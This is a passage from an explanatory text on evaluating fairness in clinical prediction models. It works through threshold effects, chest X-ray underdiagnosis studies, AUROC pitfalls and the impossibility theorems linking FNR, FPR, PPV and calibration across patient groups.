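The choice of margin strongly affects whether a study can establish equivalence. Watson and colleagues illustrate their method with the four-fifths rule, under which the ratio of two groups' rates must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. They applied it to the colorectal cancer data of Khor and colleagues, comparing 1,981 patients from minority groups with 2,249 White patients. Although sensitivity and the FNR describe the same errors, the sample was large enough to establish equivalence for sensitivity but had almost no chance of doing so for the FNR.

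A ratio of sensitivities makes the difference between groups look much smaller than the matching ratio of FNRs does, as in the worked example. If sensitivity is 0.927 in one group, a sensitivity of 0.74 in the other would pass the four-fifths rule, even though the FNRs would be 0.073 and 0.26. If the rule were applied to the FNR instead, the second group's FNR would have to be between 0.058 and 0.091. Watson and colleagues do not recommend the four-fifths rule for clinical use. They point out that a model could pass it while finding 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another, and suggest choosing a margin based on how many additional missed cases would be tolerable.

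A margin in percentage points leads to the same conclusion for sensitivity and the FNR, but a narrow margin requires a lot of data. If the true FNR is 0.20 in both groups, an evaluator needs about 1,100 patients with the condition in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the two FNRs differ by less than 0.05. If one person in ten has the condition, the evaluator needs about 11,000 patients per group, which is more than the whole data set in the worked example.

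## Finding the cause of a difference

If a difference in error rates is too large to be due to chance, the evaluator has to find its cause, because the remedy depends on it. The classifier may be less reliable in one group at scoring patients with the condition above patients without it. Fixing that takes a better model. The classifier may instead rank patients equally well in every group but give one group higher scores overall, so that the shared threshold falls at a different point in that group's scores. A hospital can address that without retraining the model. The groups may also contain different kinds of patients. If a larger share of one group's cases are at an early stage, when the disease is harder to detect in anyone, the classifier will miss a larger share of that group's cases even if it treats similar patients alike.

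Errors in the recorded diagnoses can imitate any of these causes, so an evaluator should examine the labels first.

### One threshold, two sets of error rates

Suppose that in group A, the scores of patients without the condition have a mean of 0 and the scores of patients with it have a mean of 2. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier labels a patient positive at a score of 1 or more. In group B, every score is 0.5 higher.

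Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the mean scores without and with the condition, $t$ the threshold, and $\Phi(x)$ the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{FPR} = 1-\Phi(t-\mu_0) \qquad \mathrm{FNR} = \Phi(t-\mu_1) \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The last formula holds because the score of a random patient with the condition minus the score of a random patient without it is also normally distributed, with mean $\mu_1-\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$.

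| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score without the condition | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean score with the condition | 2 | 2.5 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| FPR at a threshold of 1 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| FNR at a threshold of 1 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The patients in group B are still in the same order, so the AUROC is the same as in group A, but group B's FPR is almost double group A's and its FNR is less than half. A threshold of 1.5 in group B would bring both rates back to 0.16.

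In group C, the difference comes from poor ranking instead. Patients with the condition have a mean score of only 1.5, and patients without it have a mean of 0, as in group A. The AUROC is 0.86. At a threshold of 1, the FPR is still 0.16, but the FNR is 0.31. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would make both rates 0.23, and no threshold would bring both down to 0.16.

The invented data set of 10,000 patients has no scores, but its error rates allow a rough estimate. If the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between the two means is

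$$\mu_1-\mu_0 = \Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + \Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FPR})$$

This comes to 2.12 for White patients, 2.17 for South Asian patients and 2.12 for Black patients, corresponding to AUROCs of 0.93, 0.94 and 0.93. On this assumption, the classifier ranks patients almost equally well within each of the three groups. Its scores are about a third of a standard deviation lower for South Asian patients than for White patients, and a little under half a standard deviation higher for Black patients than for White patients.

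A difference between the groups' patients could produce the same FNRs. Suppose the classifier misses 35% of mild cases and 5% of severe cases, whatever the patient's ethnicity.

| Group | Mild cases | Severe cases | Missed mild | Missed severe | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 400 | 140 | 20 | 0.20 |
| South Asian | 100 | 20 | 35 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Black | 20 | 100 | 7 | 5 | 0.10 |

The FPRs would need a similar explanation, for example that more of the Black patients without the condition had another disease that resembles it. The evaluator therefore cannot identify the cause from error rates alone, and also needs the scores and some facts about the patients.

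### The chest X-ray debate

Research on chest X-rays shows how hard it can be to choose between these explanations. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained deep learning models on 707,626 images from three public data sets, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. They studied the label "no finding", which means the image shows no disease. A false positive for this label is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy, so it corresponds to a false negative in a classifier that looks for disease. They called the rate of these errors the underdiagnosis rate.

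In MIMIC-CXR, the only data set for which patients' race was available, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for Black patients, Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20 and patients with Medicaid insurance. It was also higher for Hispanic women than for White women.

In the groups where the models called more sick patients healthy, they also called fewer healthy patients sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that this pattern pointed to selective underdiagnosis, because a model that was merely less reliable for some groups would make more errors of both kinds. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found the same pattern in a foundation model, a large pretrained model that developers can apply to many tasks. The argument is a good one against random error, but it does not rule out a shared threshold as the cause, since groups A and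 B have the same pattern and no difference in ranking.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, objected that the experiment could not separate bias in the models from bias in the data, because the groups differed in age and in how common each disease was. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, the label "no finding" applied to 7% of White, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black patients. Among women under 40, it applied to 15%, 14% and 21%. A model can learn that young patients more often have clear X-rays and give them higher "no finding" scores. At a single threshold, it will then label more of the sick young patients healthy. Bernhardt and colleagues thought developers could correct for such differences, for instance by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds.

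Their other objection concerned the labels. If doctors had underdiagnosed one group, their mistakes would be in both the training and test data, because the researchers had split each data set at random. A model that copied the mistakes would then look accurate, while one that detected the missed disease would seem wrong. The labels also came from software that reads radiologists' reports. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) for "no finding" was only 0.76 when compared with radiologists' own annotations. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had also warned that the labels might contain doctors' biases, but feared that the models would amplify them. Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the models were fair.

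In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the difference came from the mix of patients. They trained one model on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR, and set each threshold to give an overall FPR of 0.20. For "no finding", the AUROC was nearly the same for White, Asian and Black patients, at 0.87 to 0.88 in CheXpert and 0.85 to 0.86 in MIMIC-CXR. Black patients had the highest FPR and the highest sensitivity in both datasets, which is the pattern a shift in scores would produce. The researchers then resampled the test images so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same prevalence of disease.

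| FPR | Test images | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | Original | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| | Resampled | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | Original | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| | Resampled | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | Original | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| | Resampled | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | Original | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
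| | Resampled | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

For "no finding", resampling removed the difference in CheXpert and most of it in MIMIC-CXR. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), much of the difference remained. Black patients still had fewer false alarms and more missed cases than White patients, with a sensitivity of 0.72 compared with 0.78 in CheXpert. The mix of patients therefore explains the "no finding" result, which started the debate, better than it explains differences for a specific disease.

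Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other data set. The differences between groups stayed much the same, which suggested to them that the test images mattered more than anything the models had learned. But the labels in both data sets came from the same kind of software, so a labelling bias common to both would also have remained when the test sets were swapped.

Another possible cause is the way hospitals take the images. Lotter reported in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) that accounting for technical factors reduced underdiagnosis bias. One method was to choose one threshold for X-rays taken from front to back and another for those taken from back to front. These thresholds don't use race but still narrowed the racial difference, which suggests that part of it came from differences between the types of image.

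### The same comparison in 133 models

Most of this evidence came from a few models and one or two labels. To test whether the pattern was general, Lotfinia and colleagues built 133 classifiers from 13 public image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Of these, 117 each detected one of 13 findings on chest X-rays, 8 detected skin cancer and 8 detected glaucoma. Each classifier had one threshold for all patients, chosen to detect 80% of cases in a separate set of images.

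Across all chest X-ray patients, the range in FPR between race groups was significant for all 117 classifiers, and the range in AUROC was significant for 40. But all 552 Hispanic patients were in MIMIC-CXR, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients were in CheXpert, which came from a different hospital, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. The researchers therefore repeated the tests within each hospital.

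| Hospital data set | Measure | Median range | Range expected by chance | Classifiers with a significant range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | AUROC | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 of 117 |
| MIMIC-CXR | FPR | 0.118 | 0.038 | 107 of 117 |
| CheXpert | AUROC | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 of 117 |
| CheXpert | FPR | 0.059 | 0.029 | 54 of 117 |

In MIMIC-CXR, the typical classifier's false positive rate was about 12 percentage points higher in one race group than in another, while chance alone would produce a difference of about 4 points. No difference in AUROC was significant in either hospital. When the researchers compared only patients in the same hospital and age band whose X-rays had the same view, the difference in false positive rate was still significant for 88 classifiers, and no classifier had a significant difference in AUROC.

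If the shared threshold is the cause, the group with the fewest false alarms should also have the most missed cases. In MIMIC-CXR, the same race group had the lowest FPR and the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 classifiers, about twice the 29 expected if the two were unrelated. The evidence was weaker in CheXpert, where this happened in 48 classifiers and 39 were expected. The range in sensitivity across race groups was not significant for any classifier in either hospital.

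Patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR illustrate the effect of such a threshold shift. Among X-rays without the finding, the typical classifier raised false alarms on 13% of those from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from White patients. Among X-rays with the finding, it detected the finding in 50% of those from Hispanic patients and 70% of those from White patients. A hospital that looked only at false alarms would conclude that the classifiers worked better for Hispanic patients, even though they missed half of those patients' findings. These misses are just as harmful to patients when a threshold causes them.

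Changing the encoder made little difference to the range in FPR. Lotfinia and colleagues built 299 more chest X-ray classifiers, most with encoders they had trained themselves. The median range in FPR within hospitals was 0.096 when the encoder's training images included equal numbers from each race group, and 0.089 when they did not. It was 0.093 with an untrained encoder that had random settings. They still fitted the final step of every classifier to the unbalanced data, so these results do not rule out a benefit from balancing the data for that step too.

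Age gave a different result from race. Within hospitals, the AUROC differed significantly between age bands for 64 of the 117 classifiers, so part of the disparity came from how well the classifiers ranked patients. Age also explained most of an apparent difference by insurance, because most patients with Medicare are over 60 and most with Medicaid or private insurance are not. The AUROC differed by insurance for 59 classifiers within hospitals, but for none when the researchers compared patients of similar age. The same comparison reduced the number of classifiers with a significant difference in FPR from 116 to 18.

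The lack of a significant difference in AUROC between race groups does not show that the classifiers ranked the groups equally well, because the test can miss real differences. In MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC range for the typical classifier had to be about 0.08 to reach significance, even before correction for multiple tests. It had to be 0.14 when the researchers compared only patients with the same hospital, view and age band. In their experiment with added noise, the test detected a difference in AUROC only 25% of the time when the noise was half as variable as the scores (a median range of 0.042), and 64% of the time when it was as variable as the scores (0.078).

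A moderate difference in ranking could therefore have gone unnoticed in MIMIC-CXR, where the median AUROC range was somewhat larger than chance would produce. The evidence for equal ranking is stronger in CheXpert, where the median range was almost exactly what chance would produce. For skin and eye images, no measure differed significantly by skin type, race or ethnicity, but the groups were small. Only two of the chest X-ray data sets recorded race, and both came from American hospitals. The researchers did not test whether changing the thresholds would remove the differences. They recommend examining the threshold before retraining a model. This is sensible even if the ranking also differs a little, because the check needs only scores and labels that the evaluator already has.

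### When a higher AUROC is not reassuring

Comparing AUROCs helps to show whether a difference between groups comes from how well the model ranks patients or from the threshold, but the AUROC also depends on which patients a group contains. For example, a model might give every patient exactly the right risk in two groups of 1,000, each with 200 patients who will have the outcome. If one group mixes low-risk and high-risk patients, while patients in the other all have fairly similar risks, the AUROC will be higher in the first group.

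| | Varied group | Uniform group |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk half | 500 patients at 5% | 500 patients at 15% |
| Higher-risk half | 500 patients at 35% | 500 patients at 25% |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| FNR at a threshold of 20% | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| FPR at a threshold of 20% | 0.41 | 0.47 |

The model is equally good in both groups, but its AUROC is much higher in the varied group because it is easier to tell a 35% risk from a 5% risk than a 25% risk from a 15% risk.

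*Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) investigates the researchers' own model for predicting which patients will still be taking opioids months after surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients. The researchers had expected it to do worse for Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the 24,040 patients in the Michigan data. A second opioid model had AUROCs of 0.71 for Black patients and 0.59 for White patients, though that difference was not significant.

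The Black patients varied more than the White patients in predicted risk, other illnesses and the disadvantage of their neighbourhoods. The researchers matched each Black patient in the test data with the one or two most similar White patients, using the predictors from both models and gender. The first model's AUROC among the matched White patients was 0.88 with one match per Black patient and 0.89 with two, and it no longer differed significantly from the AUROC among Black patients.

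Ladhania and colleagues conclude that patient characteristics could explain much of the difference. The gap shrank from 0.066 to about 0.04 after matching, so the matched characteristics account for perhaps a third to a half of it. The loss of statistical significance is only weak evidence for their conclusion, because matching also discarded most of the White patients, which made any difference harder to detect.

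Most other measures also looked better for Black patients, but specificity was worse, so the model raised more false alarms among them. A hospital that compared only AUROCs would have missed this. The researchers suggest that specificity was worse because 26% of Black patients had the outcome, compared with 20% of White patients, which raises Black patients' scores relative to a fixed threshold.

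The researchers interpret their results as a sign of "upstream bias", such as unequal care that affects the data before anyone trains a model. Matching can show that the groups contain different patients, but not why they differ. The researchers accept that their evidence is consistent with upstream bias but does not prove it. They recommend a matched comparison whenever a report gives the AUROC by group.

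### Too few cases to tell

In *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 5,911 chest scans from an American screening trial. One model, Venkadesh21, estimates whether a nodule, a small spot on the lung, is cancerous. At a threshold that gave an overall specificity of 90%, its sensitivity was 0.69 for White participants and 0.39 for Black participants (FNRs of 0.31 and 0.61). This difference is large, but it is harder to explain because one group was small. The AUROCs were 0.89 and 0.82, and did not differ significantly (p = 0.14).

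The threshold alone probably does not explain the whole difference in sensitivity. The FPR was 0.10 for White participants and 0.07 for Black participants, so the scores of Black participants without cancer were only slightly lower. If the scores were normally distributed and the model ranked both groups equally well, that shift would reduce sensitivity from 0.69 to about 0.62. The remaining drop to 0.39 would have to come from poorer ranking, different patients or chance. Chance is a serious possibility, because only 28 of the scans with cancer came from Black participants, and the 95% interval for their sensitivity runs from about 0.2 to 0.6.

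Gaur and colleagues looked for clinical explanations among the ten characteristics that differed most between Black and White participants. For each characteristic, they compared the two groups among participants who had it and among those who did not. If the difference persisted in either comparison, they ruled the characteristic out as an explanation. For example, 54% of Black participants had high blood pressure, compared with 33% of White participants. Among participants with high blood pressure, sensitivity was 0.19 for Black participants and 0.65 for White participants, so they ruled out high blood pressure.

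None of the characteristics explained the difference, and the researchers concluded that it was an unfair bias, probably due to the small number of Black participants in the training data. That conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. The comparison for high blood pressure included only 16 scans with cancer from Black participants, and the researchers could not examine combinations of characteristics. They also could not establish whether Black and White participants had different types or sizes of nodule, which matters a great deal because the nodule is the model's only input. The cause of the difference is therefore unknown, but the difference is a strong reason to test the model on more Black patients before using it.

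In the same evaluation, poor ranking was clearer in Sybil, a model that estimates cancer risk from the whole scan. Its AUROC was 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men, a highly significant difference. Men made up 58% of its training data, so a larger share of the training data does not guarantee better performance. The difference was smaller and no longer significant among people of similar height, but Gaur and colleagues did not accept height as a clinical explanation because it has no strong link to lung cancer.

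### Why the best possible model can have unequal error rates

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that evaluators should normally expect differences between groups, whereas all of the studies above treat a difference as something that needs an explanation. Even with unlimited, representative data and correct labels, a model that is the best possible for every group will usually have error rates that differ between groups.

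For example, in the two groups of 1,000 patients, the model gave every patient's exact risk, so no other model could predict better from the same information. It still missed 12.5% of the patients with the outcome in one group and 37.5% in the other, because error rates depend on how many patients in a group have risks near the threshold and how many have risks far from it. Where social conditions make some ethnic groups sicker than others, their risk distributions will also differ.

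Pfohl and colleagues examined several ways groups can differ. The patients may differ in characteristics such as age, the same characteristics may carry a different risk, or the same disease may look different in each group. The best model does not guarantee equal FNRs and FPRs in any of these situations. The one exception they found is that if a condition is more common in one group but looks the same in every group, a model that does not use group membership will have equal error rates. Giving that model the patient's group would improve its predictions but make the error rates unequal, because it would raise everyone's score in the group where the condition is more common.

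Evaluators can test whether a particular characteristic explains a difference by reweighting the patients. To check the South Asian FNR, they would take everyone with the condition and give more weight to patients who resemble the South Asian patients on that characteristic. They would then calculate

$$T_g = \mathrm{FNR}_g - \mathrm{FNR}_{\text{all, reweighted to resemble } g}$$

In the example with mild and severe cases, five in six South Asian patients with the condition have a mild case. If all patients with the condition had that mix, the FNR would be 5/6 × 0.35 + 1/6 × 0.05 = 0.30, the same as the South Asian rate. $T_g$ is zero, so severity explains the whole difference.

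A value of zero does not mean that the model is good. The classifier might miss mild cases because its training data included few South Asian patients and therefore few mild cases. Better training data would then help South Asian patients most, but the reweighted comparison would still give zero. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their method mostly behaved as their theory predicted on simulated data and on American census data about income and health insurance, but they did not test it on clinical records.

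Their argument applies only if accurate prediction for every group is the right goal and the data are free of bias, which they warn against taking for granted. It shows that unequal error rates do not prove a model is faulty, but a developer still needs evidence that the model predicts well for the group concerned before dismissing a difference as harmless.

### An order of checks

If chance does not explain a difference between groups, an evaluator can look for the cause in this order. The early checks take little effort, and skipping them can make the later ones misleading.

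1. **Check the labels.** Compare recorded prevalence with outside estimates and review a sample of charts in each group. If doctors missed more cases in one group, none of the later comparisons is reliable.
2. **Separate the hospitals.** Recalculate the rates within each hospital and, for images, within each view or type of machine. A difference that disappears was probably between places or types of image.
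3. **Compare the ranking.** Calculate the AUROC for each group with its confidence interval, and plot sensitivity against FPR at every possible threshold. If the curves lie close together but the shared threshold falls at different points on them, the threshold is the likely cause. If the intervals are wide, record the ranking as unknown.
4. **Compare the patients.** Look at age, severity, other illnesses and the spread of predicted risks, then match or reweight the groups on whatever differs. Do this even if the AUROCs are similar, because a difference in age or prevalence can shift a group's scores. Judge the result by how far the gap shrinks, since matching reduces the sample and can make a difference non-significant by itself.
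5. **Examine the model.** If similar patients still have different error rates, check how many patients with the condition the training data included from each group, and whether the inputs are equally complete and accurate for all of them. Running a second classifier on the same patients also helps. If only one of the two shows the difference, and there are enough cases to be sure of that, the way its developers built it is the more likely cause.

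## Trade-offs between false negatives, false positives and other measures

When a shared threshold causes a difference between groups, lowering it reduces missed cases but increases false alarms in every group. The gap between groups may shrink for one kind of error while it grows for the other. Changing the model can have similar side effects. If a condition is more common in one group than in another, no realistic classifier can have exactly the same FNR, FPR and PPV in both.

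### Moving a shared threshold

Suppose again, as in the search for a cause, that each group's scores in the worked example follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Raising the threshold by $\delta$ standard deviations changes a group's rates to

$$\mathrm{FNR}_g(\delta) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FNR}_g)+\delta\big) \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_g(\delta) = 1-\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FPR}_g)+\delta\big)$$

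For South Asian patients, the FNR is 0.30 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.30)$ is −0.52. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation raises the FNR to $\Phi(0.48)$, or 0.68. South Asian and Black patients have the most extreme FNR and FPR at every threshold, so the table leaves out the other two groups.

| Threshold | FNR, South Asian | FNR, Black | FNR range | FPR, South Asian | FPR, Black | FPR range | Balanced accuracy range |
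|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 SD lower | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 1 SD lower | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Current | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| 1 SD higher | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 SD higher | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
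| Everyone negative | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation cuts the FNR range from 0.20 to 0.05. Across all four groups, the classifier would miss about 36 patients instead of 213, but it would raise about 3,480 false alarms instead of 918. That is more than 14 extra false alarms for each extra case found. More than half of the Black patients without the condition would get a false alarm, and the FPR range would double to 0.30.

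Raising the threshold has the opposite effect at first. The FPR range almost disappears, and the FNR range grows to 0.29. As the threshold keeps rising, the FNR range shrinks again because the classifier misses most patients in every group. At either extreme, all three ranges are zero, but the classifier is useless.

The range of balanced accuracy across ethnic groups is only 0.025 at the current threshold, but about five times as large one standard deviation above or below it. The range is small at the current threshold because the gaps in FNR and FPR happen to largely cancel there. A hospital that moved the threshold for clinical reasons could greatly increase this range without changing how well the model ranks patients.

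A developer who tried many thresholds and kept the one with the smallest FNR range would end up with a threshold near one of the extremes. It is safer to choose the threshold on clinical grounds first and then measure the ranges there. Similarly, one classifier may have a smaller range than another only because its threshold is more extreme.

### Why FNR, FPR and PPV cannot all be equal

The best-known dispute over unequal error rates concerned COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts to rate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, which is a difference in FPR. The company that sells COMPAS replied that black and white defendants rated high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend, meaning that the PPVs were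 about equal.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. Take a group of $n$ patients with prevalence $\pi$. The classifier correctly labels $(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,\pi n$ of them positive and raises $\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\pi)\,n$ false alarms. The number of false alarms for each true positive is therefore

$$\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} = \frac{\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\pi)}{(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,\pi}$$

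Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\times(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. Their FPRs can then be equal only if their prevalences are equal or the classifier raises no false alarms.

In the worked example, 10% of White patients and 15% of Black patients have the condition. Suppose a new classifier had a PPV of 0.50 and an FNR of 0.20 in both groups. A PPV of 0.50 means one false alarm for each case found. Among 1,000 White patients, the classifier would find 80 of the 100 cases and raise 80 false alarms among the 900 patients without the condition, an FPR of 0.089. Among 1,000 Black patients, it would find 120 of the 150 cases and raise 120 false alarms among the 850 without it, an FPR of 0.141.

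The hospital could require an FPR of 0.089 for Black patients too and let the FNR vary instead. To keep the PPV at 0.50, the classifier would then have to miss half of the Black patients with the condition.

In the court records that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. COMPAS had roughly equal PPVs for the two groups at the cut-offs in dispute, so its FNRs and FPRs could not both have been equal. This shows only that ProPublica and the company were describing the same set of predictions, not that the score was fair.

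### Calibration and average scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to a classifier's positive and negative calls. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Among the people in each group with a given score, the share who have the condition equals the score.
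- **Balance for the positive class.** People with the condition have the same average score in every group.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People without the condition have the same average score in every group.

The two balance conditions resemble equal FNRs and equal FPRs, but they compare average scores instead of counting errors at a threshold. By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same prevalence.

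The proof starts from calibration. If 100 patients each have a score of 0.3 and the score is calibrated, 30 of them have the condition, and their scores also add up to 30. Adding up every score in a group therefore gives the number of patients with the condition. Let $y$ be the average score of patients with the condition and $x$ the average score of patients without it. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

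$$\pi y + (1-\pi)x = \pi \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad x = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,(1-y)$$

If a risk score is calibrated in two groups, it can average 0.60 among people with the condition in both. Its average among people without the condition must then be 0.044 in a group where the prevalence is 10% and 0.071 in a group where it is 15%. Both averages can match across these groups only if the prediction is perfect, with a score of 1 for everyone who has the condition and 0 for everyone who doesn't.

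When two groups have equal prevalence, a score can meet all three conditions, but it may not. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a score that assigns everyone the overall prevalence, which meets all three but does not help a doctor distinguish between patients. More informative scores may not meet them all. The two groups of 1,000 patients in the discussion of AUROC both had a prevalence of 20% and perfectly calibrated scores, but patients who went on to have the outcome had an average score of 0.31 in the varied group and 0.21 in the uniform group. At the 20% threshold, the PPV was 0.35 in the varied group and 0.25 in the uniform group. As Chouldechova points out, a calibrated score can have unequal PPVs because PPV also depends on how far above the threshold each group's scores lie.

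*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) found that, under very general conditions, training a model for low prediction error alone often makes it calibrated within groups. If a developer does nothing about fairness, the model is therefore likely to be roughly calibrated in each group and to have unequal error rates wherever prevalence differs.

### What the theorems still allow

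Hospitals do not need exact equality, so the size of the gaps that are unavoidable under the theorems matters in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal. When prevalences differ only moderately, the unavoidable gaps may be small.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of FNR, FPR and PPV that two groups could have within a given tolerance. They used a grid of whole percentage points and every pair of prevalences from 1% to 99%. With no tolerance, they found 3,640 combinations, all for groups with equal prevalence. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points on each measure, they found 199,314. At a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained when the prevalences differed by less than 20 points. More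 combinations were possible when both prevalences were close to 50% than when both were low. This is less encouraging for medicine, since most conditions are uncommon.

In the example with prevalences of 10% and 15%, all three measures can be kept within a tolerance of 5 percentage points between groups. If the FNR is 0.20 in both groups and PPV differs slightly, at 0.48 for White patients and 0.52 for Black patients, the FPRs are 0.096 and 0.130, respectively.

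However, a tolerance in percentage points can be misleading when a measure is small. Suppose two groups have prevalences of 9.5% and 13.8%, and a classifier has a PPV of 0.15 and an FNR of 0.07 in both. The identity then gives FPRs of 0.55 and 0.84. Letting the PPVs differ by five percentage points, at 0.125 and 0.175, would bring the FPRs to 0.68 and 0.70, but the first group would have seven false alarms for each true positive and the second fewer than five.

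Bell and colleagues also used a computer program to search each of five real data sets for a group of people to flag that met the limits on all three measures without lowering the PPV. The program often found one, but the search used everyone's actual outcome, so the results don't show that a model could have found such a group from the information available beforehand.

One data set covered 520 patients at a hospital in Bangladesh, where 90% of the women and 45% of the men were positive for diabetes risk. The program could meet the limits only by flagging between 5% and 10% of patients. Because 62% of all patients were positive, that would miss at least five in six of the people at risk. The groups were similar partly because the selection missed most cases in both.

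Bell and colleagues proved that when evaluators divide ethnic groups further, for example by sex, the largest difference in prevalence stays the same or grows. Prevalence may differ more between Black women and White men than between Black and White patients as a whole, which leaves fewer ways to make all three measures similar.

A developer can also give up one requirement completely. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) required calibrated scores and equal error rates at a single threshold, but not equal average scores or equal PPVs. They proved that this is possible if there is a classifier with equal error rates whose PPV in each group is at least as high as the threshold, and if the share of patients classified as negative who have the condition is below the threshold in each group.

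In the earlier example, the classifier has an FNR of 0.20 and an FPR of 0.10 in both groups, and prevalence is 10% in one group and 15% in the other.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 15% |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Share of patients called negative who have the condition | 0.024 | 0.038 |

The developer can use these four figures as the scores. Each patient called positive in the first group gets a score of 0.47, each patient called negative gets 0.024, and so on. The scores are calibrated, and any shared threshold between 0.038 and 0.47 gives the same error rates in both groups. But each group has only two scores, so doctors cannot use them to distinguish between patients with the same call. Reich and Vijaykumar describe how to search for more informative scores and report that their method removed the error-rate differences in COMPAS while keeping it calibrated. The PPVs are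 still unequal, and the method needs each person's group to calculate the score.

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) kept calibration and required only one kind of error to be equal across groups, measured from average scores as in Kleinberg's theorem. If no better model is available for the worse-served group, equalising that error requires making the scores less informative for the better-served group. The developer replaces the scores of some randomly chosen patients in the better-served group with that group's prevalence.

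Suppose patients with the condition have an average score of 0.70 in one group and 0.60 in another, and the first group's prevalence is 10%. Replacing the scores of one in six patients in the first group with that prevalence lowers its average to 5/6 × 0.70 + 1/6 × 0.10 = 0.60. The two averages now match, but one in six patients in the first group gets a score that uses nothing from their records, and nobody in the second group benefits. Pleiss and colleagues call this solution unsatisfactory, especially in health care, and suggest that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may be better than pursuing a weakened form of both.

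Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, accept that developers have to make such choices, but argue that patients can complain of unfairness only in the final decision, which a clinician usually makes. A doctor who knows that a classifier misses more South Asian patients could order further tests for those with negative results. But doctors may also introduce new differences. Grote and Keeling knew of no experiment on this in health care, but they cite one on criminal justice in which people who saw an algorithm's risk scores tended to adjust them upwards for Black defendants and downwards for white defendants.

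### A calibrated score with unequal errors: SPARRA

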